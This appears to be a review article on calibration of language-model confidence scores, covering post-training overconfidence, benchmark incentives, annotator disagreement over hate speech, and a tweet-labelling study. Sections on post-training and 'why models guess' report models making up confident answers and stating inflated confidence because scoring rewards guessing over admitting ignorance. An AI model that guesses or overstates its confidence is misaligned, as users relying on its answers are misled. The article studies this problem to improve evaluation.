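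When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", the models' accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not help. Their explanation is that a model can do well on an ordinary multiple-choice question by comparing the options, without judging whether any of them is right. Many labelling schemes have a similar option, such as "neither" in the scheme for tweets about British politics, so good calibration on ordinary exam questions may not extend to these schemes.

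### What later training does to calibration

After pretraining, the models people use go through post-training. Developers first train them on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then usually reward them for answers that people prefer or that a program can check (reinforcement learning).

Pretraining encourages calibration because of how it scores the model. The penalty for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in the training text a certain kind of question has answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of *q*, its average penalty is

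$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q),$$

which is lowest at *q* = 0.7. Reinforcement learning can score the model differently. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, the average reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,$$

which is highest at *q* = 1. The model earns most by always answering A, and its token probability then no longer shows that A is wrong 30% of the time.

GPT-4 is the standard example of post-training harming calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model was well calibrated, but after reinforcement learning its confidence no longer matched its accuracy. OpenAI published the calibration diagrams in its 2023 technical report, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprinted them in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that post-training can harm calibration even while it improves accuracy.

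Later experiments examined the training stages separately. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the open model Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one trained further on pairs of answers to favour the one people preferred. Only the third was badly miscalibrated. The calculation above would predict this, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining but preference training does not. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) tracked a small model, Pythia 2.8B, through reinforcement learning and found that its entropy fell steadily.

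The effect can be large in commercial models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that GPT-4o had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21, and that adjusting its scores with a small pretrained model reduced this to 0.07. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o had a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of the questions in the MMLU exam, and the cheaper GPT-4o mini on 45.7%. These ties are a problem for triage because the scores cannot rank the tied questions.

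The worst calibration figures come from questions that models mostly get wrong. *BAS* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.3-70B, on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. The ECE was typically between 0.6 and 0.9. Since the models were overconfident, an ECE of 0.9 means that at most 10% of the answers were correct. Using a sample of checked answers to adjust the confidence scores reduced the ECE to a few hundredths. But calibrated scores must average close to the accuracy, so most of them must have been very low, and a user who followed them would have accepted few answers.

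A model's confidence scores can remain informative after post-training, even if they are miscalibrated. Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained with human feedback that seemed badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. With two possible answers, that temperature lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.86 and leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Training had mostly made that model's scores too extreme. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature could not repair.

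*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) studied the newer Qwen3 models, whose developers had already used reinforcement learning. Further supervised fine-tuning, partly on the models' own correct answers, brought the average ECE to 0.034 and the AUROC to 0.879. With further reinforcement learning instead, the ECE was 0.135, slightly lower than before, but only because accuracy had risen towards the models' high confidence.

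According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own in a conversation than in the same answer from a user. This can distort P(True), in which the model assesses an answer it has just given. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage does not reliably solve the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities after post-training, but also work in which it was too high.

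### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess when they do not know an answer, instead of saying so, because the tests that developers use to compare them reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

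Their proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a penalty of three points, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. To do well at every penalty, a model needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right.

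A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so o4-mini would rank higher by that measure. When the prompt explained the scoring, including when to guess, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. Its refusals had depended partly on its policy for when to answer, and it had withheld some correct answers.

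The same paper tested a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did not, the system declined to answer. Errors fell for all four models, but so did the number of correct answers. A developer judged on accuracy alone would have a reason to leave this check out.

Training experiments support the argument about incentives. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a moderate reward for saying "I don't know", and they produced significantly fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance. Models also differ widely in how often they guess. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and told them they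 could answer "NA". GPT-5-nano made up an answer for 0.5% of the names, and Llama-3.2-3B for 92%.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that a calibrated pretrained model must make things up. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They use "calibrated" to describe how often the model writes a statement. A model that hasn't learned someone's birthday but reproduces the patterns of its training text will write some date, which will nearly always be wrong. The model can still be calibrated in the sense that matters for triage if the confidence it attaches to that date is about 1 in 365.

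### What the AA-Omniscience "hallucination rate" measures

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing by leading models with its AA-Omniscience test, which asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

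A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other five has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 5% of its answers are wrong. A rate of 59% therefore does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong.

The hallucination rate also does not measure calibration, because it ignores confidence. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions, gets 60 right, and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100%. Another model answers 64 of the questions, each with a confidence of 1.0, and declines the other 36. If 60 of its answers are right, its hallucination rate is only 10%, but it is overconfident, because only 94% of its answers are correct.

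The differences between the leading models therefore mainly reflect how often each one answers, rather than declines, when it would be wrong. This matters for labelling text only if the prompt lets the model decline. When the prompt requires one of two labels, Gemini 4 Argon has to guess as often as any other model, and the user has only the confidence scores to judge the labels by.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

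If ordinary confidence scores are unreliable, a developer can train a model to predict when it will be right. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. Their largest model, trained only on trivia questions, had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. On other tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.93 for arithmetic to 0.61 for predicting the last word of a passage, and the P(IK) scores were often badly calibrated. Adding the other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC on the last-word task to 0.85.

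P(IK) changes with the information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article with the answer. But the score may largely reflect how hard a question is for any model. The researchers tested this by training two models on different text and comparing their scores on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's P(IK) was only about six percentage points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other model got right.

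Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what such training teaches. They used ten small open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered directly, without writing out any reasoning. For each question, the researchers recorded two properties of the model's probabilities:

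- Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the correct option.
- Consistency is how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour. It equals 1 − *H*/ln *M*, where *H* is the predictive entropy and *M* the number of options. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

A model's accuracy and consistency can be very different. If it gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88. Its consistency would also be 0.88 if the favoured option were correct.

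The researchers first asked the models to state how likely they were to answer correctly. The stated numbers had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). They then trained each model, with a small added probe, to predict its own accuracy before answering. On topics held out of the training data, the correlation rose to 0.73. Part of the increase may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of taking it from the model's text.

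On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own accuracy correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). Its predicted accuracy was high when it reliably chose the right answer, but often also when it reliably chose a wrong one. With four options, it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its true accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

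On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues suspected that this was because the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas the held-out topics in science and medicine, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, did not. Two other results support this explanation. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

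The ability to track consistency also appeared earlier in training. Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned both a general measure of how settled their own answer was, which they could apply to any question, and a record of how well they did on particular kinds of question, which helped only with similar ones. They suggest that a model may be unable to detect errors it makes consistently, because it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one.

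Consistency is still useful because the better a model is at a task, the more often its consistent answers are right. This is why the correlation with accuracy could reach 0.81 on unfamiliar medical topics. But consistency is only predictive entropy on a different scale, so on unfamiliar questions this kind of training may give a user little more than the token probabilities already provided. All ten models were small, and none reasoned before answering, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

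### Tests in which the true probability is known

The tests so far show whether confidence is right over many answers, but not for any single answer, because each question has only one recorded answer. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using three small invented worlds whose rules are known exactly. In these worlds, a model reads a short memo that leaves out some of the relevant facts, then predicts whether a journal will accept a paper, whether a company will default on its debts, or whether an AI system has leaked a secret.

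The leak case is simple enough to work out by hand. A system has a secret letter, and in half of all cases it hides that letter at a fixed position in an otherwise random code. The memo reveals only that the secret is one of the eight letters from a to h. If the system hid the letter, that position must hold one of the eight. If it did not, the position holds one of them by chance in 8 of 26 cases. So when one of the eight letters appears there, the probability of a leak is

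$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 8/26} = \frac{26}{34} \approx 0.76.$$

The memo does not mention the position, so the model has to work it out from labelled examples. Dai and colleagues scored each reported probability by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true one, which is zero for a perfect report. If the true probability is 0.86, reporting 0.95 gives a divergence of 0.06 and reporting 0.50 gives 0.29.

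The comparison covered 16 current models, each with 25 examples. Eight wrote their answers as text, and eight were decision models such as Jev, which return a probability directly. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence on papers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on debts and leaks. Both write text, so no decision model gave the best probabilities in any of the three worlds. Decision models offered better value, though. They accounted for ten of the 14 cases in which no other model was both cheaper and more accurate in its probabilities, and Jev was one of these models.

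Dai and colleagues then varied the number of examples for Jev and for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model that writes text. On papers, Jev's average divergence fell from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50, while Luna's rose from 0.199 to 0.411. The journal accepts 24.1% of papers. Based on the entropies that the researchers publish, reporting 24.1% for every paper would give a divergence of about 0.36, so Luna's probabilities with 50 examples were worse than this constant estimate. But on debts, more examples helped both models.

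Dai and colleagues also used the same benchmark to test the measures themselves, calculating a calibration error for dozens of subgroups of papers and companies with the true probabilities as the predictions. The real error was zero, but the measured error was above zero at every sample size they tried, because chance differences between small groups look like miscalibration. A small measured gap is therefore weak evidence that a model is miscalibrated.

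### From exam questions to contested labels

The evidence from factual questions gives some reason to use confidence scores on contested categories. A language model produces probabilities for "sexist" and "not sexist" the same way it does for exam answers. Where the model is good at the task, its less confident answers are more often wrong, so it is reasonable to send those texts to a human reviewer.

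High confidence is harder to interpret. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not distinguish the truth from what people say. The two rarely differ on trivia questions, but people disagree about what is sexist. Suppose a model gives a certain kind of joke a 0.7 probability of being sexist because about 70% of the people whose writing it learned from would call it that. If a platform's rules count all such jokes as sexist, the model's labels are all correct and it is underconfident. If another platform's rules count none of them as sexist, the labels are all wrong at the same confidence. Calibration on exam questions cannot show which of these situations a user will face.

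The results of Yax and colleagues suggest that extra training may not solve this. A platform's own definition of hate speech may be very different from anything on which the model learned to predict its accuracy, and in that case its predictions are likely to track how consistent its answers are. Running the model repeatedly has the same weakness. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that methods that look for disagreement between a model's answers can miss errors it makes every time.

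A user therefore needs to test calibration on texts of the same kind, labelled under the same rules. An adjustment may not carry over well even from one set of quiz questions to another. Jiang and colleagues chose a temperature of 1.35 to correct UnifiedQA's overconfidence on one group of multiple-choice datasets, then applied it to a second group. That was too high for the second group, which needed only 1.13, and the model went from overconfident to underconfident on its most confident answers.

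## What counts as an error when people disagree about the label

Measuring calibration means comparing a model's confidence with whether its answers are correct, which requires a reference label. An answer key supplies this label for an exam question, but when people disagree about whether a comment is sexist, a researcher has to choose whose judgement counts. The best choice depends partly on why the annotators (the people who label the texts) disagreed.

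### Slips, ambiguous texts and disputed categories

Annotators disagree for at least three reasons. One of them may slip, for example by misreading a text or clicking on the wrong label. The text may allow two readings. Or they may understand the text in the same way but disagree about what the category covers. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, include all three in a statistical model of labelling. They illustrate it with statements that annotators label as offensive or not:

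- An annotator who does not consider "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" offensive labels it offensive once by mistake, but not the next time.
- "Oh, that's just perfect" could be sincere or sarcastic. The same annotator may change the label from one session to the next and stand by neither.
- One annotator always labels "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does. Both stand by their labels.

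Asking the same people to label a text again therefore helps distinguish these cases, but it does not catch every mistake. An annotator who considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it will give the same wrong label each time.

Chew and colleagues write annotator *i*'s own view of the correct label for text *j* as

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij},$$

where *μ<sub>j</sub>* is the interpretation that people share and *δ<sub>ij</sub>* is the lasting difference in this annotator's view. If *δ<sub>ij</sub>* is zero for everyone, the text has one correct label and every departure from it is an error. Otherwise, two annotators can give different labels without either of them making a mistake.

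Extra annotators help with slips. If each of five annotators independently slips 10% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Extra context, such as the rest of the conversation, may clarify an ambiguous text, but neither more annotators nor more context helps when the dispute is about the category.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much disagreement comes from slips. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations without seeing who had written them, and rejected 11% of their own. These self-identified errors appeared in 38% of the pairs. Removing the rejected labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a lot of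 disagreement remained. The pairs came from a collection chosen because people disagreed about them. The annotators could also read each other's explanations, so some may have been persuaded by a colleague instead of noticing a slip.

When Chew and colleagues reanalysed these labels, the results depended on how they defined an error. Annotators' odds of disagreeing with the consensus were nine times as high on pairs the researchers classed as ambiguous as on other pairs, but their odds of later rejecting their own label were about a third lower. The first result is partly circular, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to identify ambiguous pairs.

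### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

Disputes over what a category covers are the hardest to resolve. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) noted that people may dispute "This picture is painted in oils" because the paint might be tempera, while agreeing on what oil paint is. People who dispute "This picture is a work of art" may disagree about what art is. Gallie called a concept essentially contested if using it properly inevitably involves endless disputes about its proper use. His examples include art, democracy and social justice. He thought no argument could settle these disputes, but considered them genuine because each side has respectable arguments and evidence.

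According to Gallie, an essentially contested concept expresses a value judgement about something with several parts, which people can reasonably rank differently. Democracy, for example, may mean above all that a majority can remove the government, that all citizens have an equal chance of holding office, or that citizens take an active part in politics. What counts as a good example can change with circumstances, and each side knows that others use the word differently.

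Hate speech meets most of these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* describes four ways to define it: by the harm it causes, the ideas it conveys, the words it uses, or its attack on people's dignity. One of its examples, the slogan "Arabs out of France", contains no slur, so a definition based on words might exclude it. A definition based on harm could include it if the slogan helps to create an intimidating environment. A definition based on ideas would have to treat the politer "Only French Nationals should occupy France" the same way. Two annotators could agree on every fact about the slogan and still label it differently.

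Researchers who build datasets face the same choice. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) notes that academic definitions of hate speech often reflect the purpose of the research. A model calibrated on one dataset's labels may therefore be miscalibrated on another's.

"Hate speech" fits Gallie's account imperfectly. He wrote about concepts that express approval, whereas "hate speech" expresses condemnation. He also required a shared exemplar that all sides appeal to, such as the long tradition of revolts and reforms behind democracy, and hate speech has no obvious equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an essentially contested term, but also reports Alexander Brown's view that it is ambiguous, with a family of different meanings. If Brown is right, some disputes should end once people say which meaning they intend,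 but if Gallie's account applies, people will keep arguing about which meaning should govern. In either case, a model's label is correct or incorrect only relative to a particular meaning.

### Whose judgement to use

The usual reference label is the one that most annotators chose. This filters out slips and gives every text a single answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts this approach for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird. But Plank argues that much of the variation in labels is not noise, because careful annotators may still differ when a text is ambiguous, when they hold different views, or when more than one answer is right. Plank cites research that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. A majority vote discards this information, so models are trained and tested as if only one view existed.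 Plank counts slips as errors, but acknowledges that separating them from real variation is an open problem.

The majority label can also depend on who is on the panel. If 60% of a population considers a comment sexist, the majority of a random panel of five will label it "not sexist" 32% of the time. A larger panel would make this less likely, but the majority label would still leave out the views of the other 40%.

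A researcher can instead compare the model with each annotator separately, which preserves consistent minority views. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, cite work in which models that learned each annotator's labels were also better at predicting the combined label. But this method requires many labels from each person and treats their slips as correct. It also limits accuracy, because a single label can match at most 60% of annotators who split 60 to 40.

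A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each category, so the comment's reference becomes 60% sexist and 40% not sexist. This keeps the disagreement that Plank wants to preserve, but estimating the shares takes many annotators. In a random panel of five from the same population, exactly three will choose "sexist" only 35% of the time. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected judgements from 641 people, but on only 15 texts. A soft label also mixes careless mistakes with considered views, and it can hide divisions between groups. A 60 to 40 split might mean that everyone is unsure, or that everyone in one group calls the comment sexist and everyone in another disagrees.

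Experts can also write a definition and train annotators to apply it. People can then see and criticize the rule, and disagreement between annotators indicates a mistake or a gap in the rule. Röttger and colleagues tested the effect by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. On Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

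| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Use your personal judgement | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not increase agreement. That may be relevant to prompting, since many prompts contain only a short definition, and the people in the experiment needed much more detail to apply the category consistently. However, the experiment does not show that the detailed guidelines were right, because people can apply a bad rule consistently. Röttger and colleagues also warn that guidelines may ignore the views of marginalized people if the writers don't consult them.

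If hate speech is wrong because of the harm it does, the people a text targets have evidence that others lack, which is one reason to ask them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes interviews in which targets of racist speech reported lasting, cumulative harms, which an annotator looking at a single post could easily miss. Röttger and colleagues cite a project that asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them. But members of a targeted group may disagree with one another, and researchers have to decide who belongs to the group. If hate speech is defined by the words or ideas in a text, the text's effect on its targets does not determine the label.

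### The case against calibrating to the majority

Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 on every text in a test set, and two models always choose the majority label, one with a confidence of 0.60 and the other with 0.99. Both models are right every time when scored against the majority label, but only 60% of the time when scored against the label of one randomly chosen annotator.

| Confidence | ECE against the majority label | ECE against a random annotator |
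|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

The first model matches people's judgements exactly, but looks badly miscalibrated when scored against the majority label. The second looks almost perfectly calibrated on the same test, although its confidence doesn't reflect the 40% of people who would disagree.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) starts from the principle that a model should count as perfectly calibrated if its probabilities equal the shares of people choosing each label. Such a model's top choice is always the majority label, so its accuracy against the majority is 100%. Its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree, so it scores as underconfident on expected calibration error (ECE). The model can reduce its ECE only by moving its probabilities away from people's judgements.

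They tested this on about 1,500 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, using the same three categories as Weber-Genzel and colleagues. For example, people split 35 to 31 to 34 on whether a woman who "crafts a design on a loom" is sewing. A hypothetical model that exactly reproduced the human shares had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a small language model trained on the task, had an ECE of 0.14, and adjusting its temperature lowered it to 0.03.

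Baan and colleagues proposed measuring the distance from the human shares on each text instead:

$$\text{distance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - h_k|,$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the model's probability for label *k* and *h<sub>k</sub>* is the share of people who chose it. In the 60 to 40 example, the distance is 0 for the first model and 0.39 for the second. Adjusting RoBERTa's temperature reduced its average distance only from 0.26 to 0.22, even though its ECE had almost disappeared. The adjustment reduced the number of very large errors, but also the number of texts on which RoBERTa had matched people almost exactly.

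Using the majority label as the reference causes more of the problem than the formula for expected calibration error (ECE). If the reference is a random annotator's label instead, a model that reproduces the human shares has an expected calibration gap of zero. But opposite errors can cancel within a bin. If annotators split 90 to 10 on half the texts and 60 to 40 on the other half, a constant confidence of 0.75 in the majority label has an ECE of zero against a random annotator. That confidence is nevertheless 0.15 away from the human share on every text.

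Calibration to the majority still makes sense if a user wants to predict a majority vote. If 60% of the population considers a comment sexist and a new panel of five votes on it, the right confidence in "sexist" is 0.68. For a very large panel, the right confidence is close to 1. A confidence of 0.60 would be too low in both cases, even though it matches the population's split.

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, conclude that one set of probabilities cannot both represent the spread of human labels and predict the model's errors. If a model gives "sexist" and "not sexist" 50% each, people may be evenly divided, or the model may have learned too little to predict the label. They recommend using the model's probabilities for the spread of human labels and a separate method to predict its errors.

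Training on majority labels makes this harder. If annotators split 60 to 40 on a text, the usual training penalty is lowest when the model gives the majority label a probability of 0.60, but training only on the majority label moves that minimum to 1.0. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) therefore rewarded a model for stating a confidence close to the share of annotators who agreed with its label. For the 60 to 40 text, the calibration part of the reward is 1 at a confidence of 0.60 and 0.61 at a confidence of 0.99. This brought the model's confidence closer to people's judgements on sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness without making its labels less accurate. But each text had only three to six annotators, so these shares were rough.

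### Whether models reproduce human disagreement

Without such training, a model's uncertainty seems to be a poor guide to disagreement between people. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested this with 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". The researchers chose 500 comments with full agreement, 1,000 with partial agreement and 500 on which no two people shared a label.

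Researchers asked GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to label each comment 40 times, ten at each of four temperatures. For comparison, they also used a version of RoBERTa trained on the same collection of comments. They measured the difference between the spread of a model's answers and the spread of the human labels with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which here has a maximum of 1. The entropy correlation shows whether a model was more uncertain about the comments that divided people more.

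| Model | Divergence from people | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on these labels | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

Correlations of 0.20 to 0.24 are too weak for a user to tell from a model's uncertainty whether people would disagree about a particular comment. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes the answers more random, helped some models more than others. It reduced the divergence from 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.58 to 0.55 for GPT-5.4-mini. Qwen3-8B's entropy correlation also rose, from 0.11 to 0.21, but no model's correlation exceeded about 0.22 at any single temperature.

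Much of the divergence is unrelated to disagreement between people. Even on comments where all the annotators agreed, the four general models had divergences of 0.31 to 0.56, while RoBERTa's was 0.10. Three of the general models used the label "disapproval" far more often than people did. Qwen3-8B came closest to people overall, but Inoshita and colleagues attribute this to cautious answers, including a tendency to choose "neutral", rather than to a more accurate representation of how people differ.

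The models did best on emotions that people express with particular words. The correlation between the models' labels and people's was between 0.63 and 0.76 for gratitude, but between 0.10 and 0.15 for approval, which depends more on context. If the same holds for hate speech, a model's probabilities may reflect people's judgements better for open slurs than for coded insults, but the experiment did not test this.

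The human figures are also rough, because each comment had so few annotators. A second group of people would also have diverged from the first, so zero divergence is not a realistic target. RoBERTa's result is a better benchmark, though it may overstate the model's performance if some of the test comments were in its training data. The general models were small or inexpensive and answered without examples, so larger models might do better. The prompt also asked them which emotions a comment expressed, not how a group of people would label it.

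### Wrong labels and single decisions

Preserving every label has a serious drawback, because some labels are wrong. As Baan and colleagues put it in 2024, "Not all variability is desirable." In one of Weber-Genzel and colleagues' examples, the first sentence says that certain people made little effort to convert local inhabitants to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. The second says that the Jesuit presence helped to convert the inhabitants. One annotator decided that the second sentence followed from the first. All four annotators later rejected the explanation for this label, including the one who had written it. The label was one of five that the pair received, so a soft label based on the first round would give it a weight of 20%, and a model would score better if it reproduced the mistake.

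A disagreement about hate speech may also come from ignorance. If 60% of annotators do not recognize a coded insult, their label does not deserve extra weight just because they are the majority. Gallie claims only that there is no general principle for choosing between rival uses of a contested concept. His account does not require anyone to treat all views as equally good, and each side can still think the others are mistaken.

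A moderator also has to either leave a post up or take it down, however divided people are about it. Röttger and colleagues recommend collecting a range of judgements for research into people's beliefs, but applying one written rule for content moderation.

This is a good reason not to judge a moderator's decisions against soft labels, but it does not justify using the majority label instead. If the platform has a rule, the reference label should be the one that careful, trained reviewers would choose under that rule. Under a rule that covers only slurs, for example, labelling "Arabs out of France" as hateful is an error, even if most untrained annotators find the slogan hateful.

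A moderator might still want to know how people would divide over the label. A post could have a 95% chance of breaking the platform's rule while only 60% of users would call it hateful. The moderator should base the decision on the first figure, but the second gives some idea of how many users are likely to object to the decision.

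## The study of anti-sexist speech and what its numbers show

Dutta and Banducci tested five models on tweets about British politicians and concluded that the models were often highly confident when they misread anti-sexist speech. They suggest that common uncertainty measures may therefore be unreliable in politically or socially sensitive settings. The misreadings are real and some are serious, but the evidence about confidence is much weaker, because the entropy figures can't be what they appear to be and they did not measure calibration.

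### Tweets, models and prompts

The tweets were directed at female Members of Parliament during six months of 2022. Each month contained a political event likely to attract abuse, such as the sexist controversy about Angela Rayner in April or the leadership changes in September and October. The researchers favoured tweets with many likes, replies and retweets, and removed news items. Of the final 1,343 tweets, 112 had the reference label "sexist", 108 "anti-sexist" and 1,123 "neither".

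In the study, a tweet is sexist if, for example, it holds people to traditional gender roles or portrays women as less capable than men. It is anti-sexist if the speaker supports equality between the sexes or challenges sexism. Sixty of the 108 anti-sexist tweets date from April, one from March and two from May. We can therefore learn little from the data about how errors on counter-speech vary between events, although the researchers draw conclusions about this.

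Five small open models (Mistral, Llama, FlanT5, Qwen and Gemma) labelled the tweets. Each model received four prompts, and each prompt gave more instructions than the one before:

1. The role-play prompt told the model that it was an expert in linguistic nuance and British political debate.
2. The content prompt added definitions of sexist and anti-sexist speech.
3. The linguistic prompt added guidance on political context and phrasing.
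4. The few-shot prompt added three examples of each label.

The researchers tried several wordings and kept the one with the lowest perplexity, because earlier work had linked low perplexity to better performance. This choice may have made the models look more confident than other wordings would have.

### Accuracy compared with a constant answer

The right label for 83.6% of the tweets is "neither", so a program that always gave that answer would be right 83.6% of the time without detecting any sexism. Of the 20 combinations of model and prompt, only Mistral with the content prompt did better. It labeled 84.4% of the tweets correctly, 11 more than the program would.

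Macro-F1 is a better measure for such an unbalanced set. For each category, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct) with recall (the share of the category's tweets that the model finds). Macro-F1 is the average of the categories' F1 scores, so the 108 anti-sexist tweets together count as much as the 1,123 others. The table shows each model's result with the prompt that produced its highest macro-F1.

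| Model | Prompt | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Linguistic | 53.6% | 82.0% |
| FlanT5 | Role-play | 51.1% | 77.0% |
| Llama | Few-shot | 40.6% | 53.1% |
| Gemma | Few-shot | 32.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen | Role-play | 18.5% | 56.1% |
| Always "neither" | None | 30.4% | 83.6% |

By this measure, Mistral and FlanT5 are clearly better than the constant answer, but neither is good. If Mistral's average recall covers only the three intended categories, its recall and accuracy together suggest that it found roughly a third of the sexist and anti-sexist tweets with the linguistic prompt, and only about a fifth with the content prompt, which gave the best accuracy in the study.

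Adding definitions or examples to the prompts did not reliably improve accuracy. Definitions cut Llama's accuracy on the role-play prompt from 67.9% to 38.6%, and examples cut Mistral's on the linguistic prompt from 82.0% to 71.2%. Gemma improved with examples, but from a very low level.

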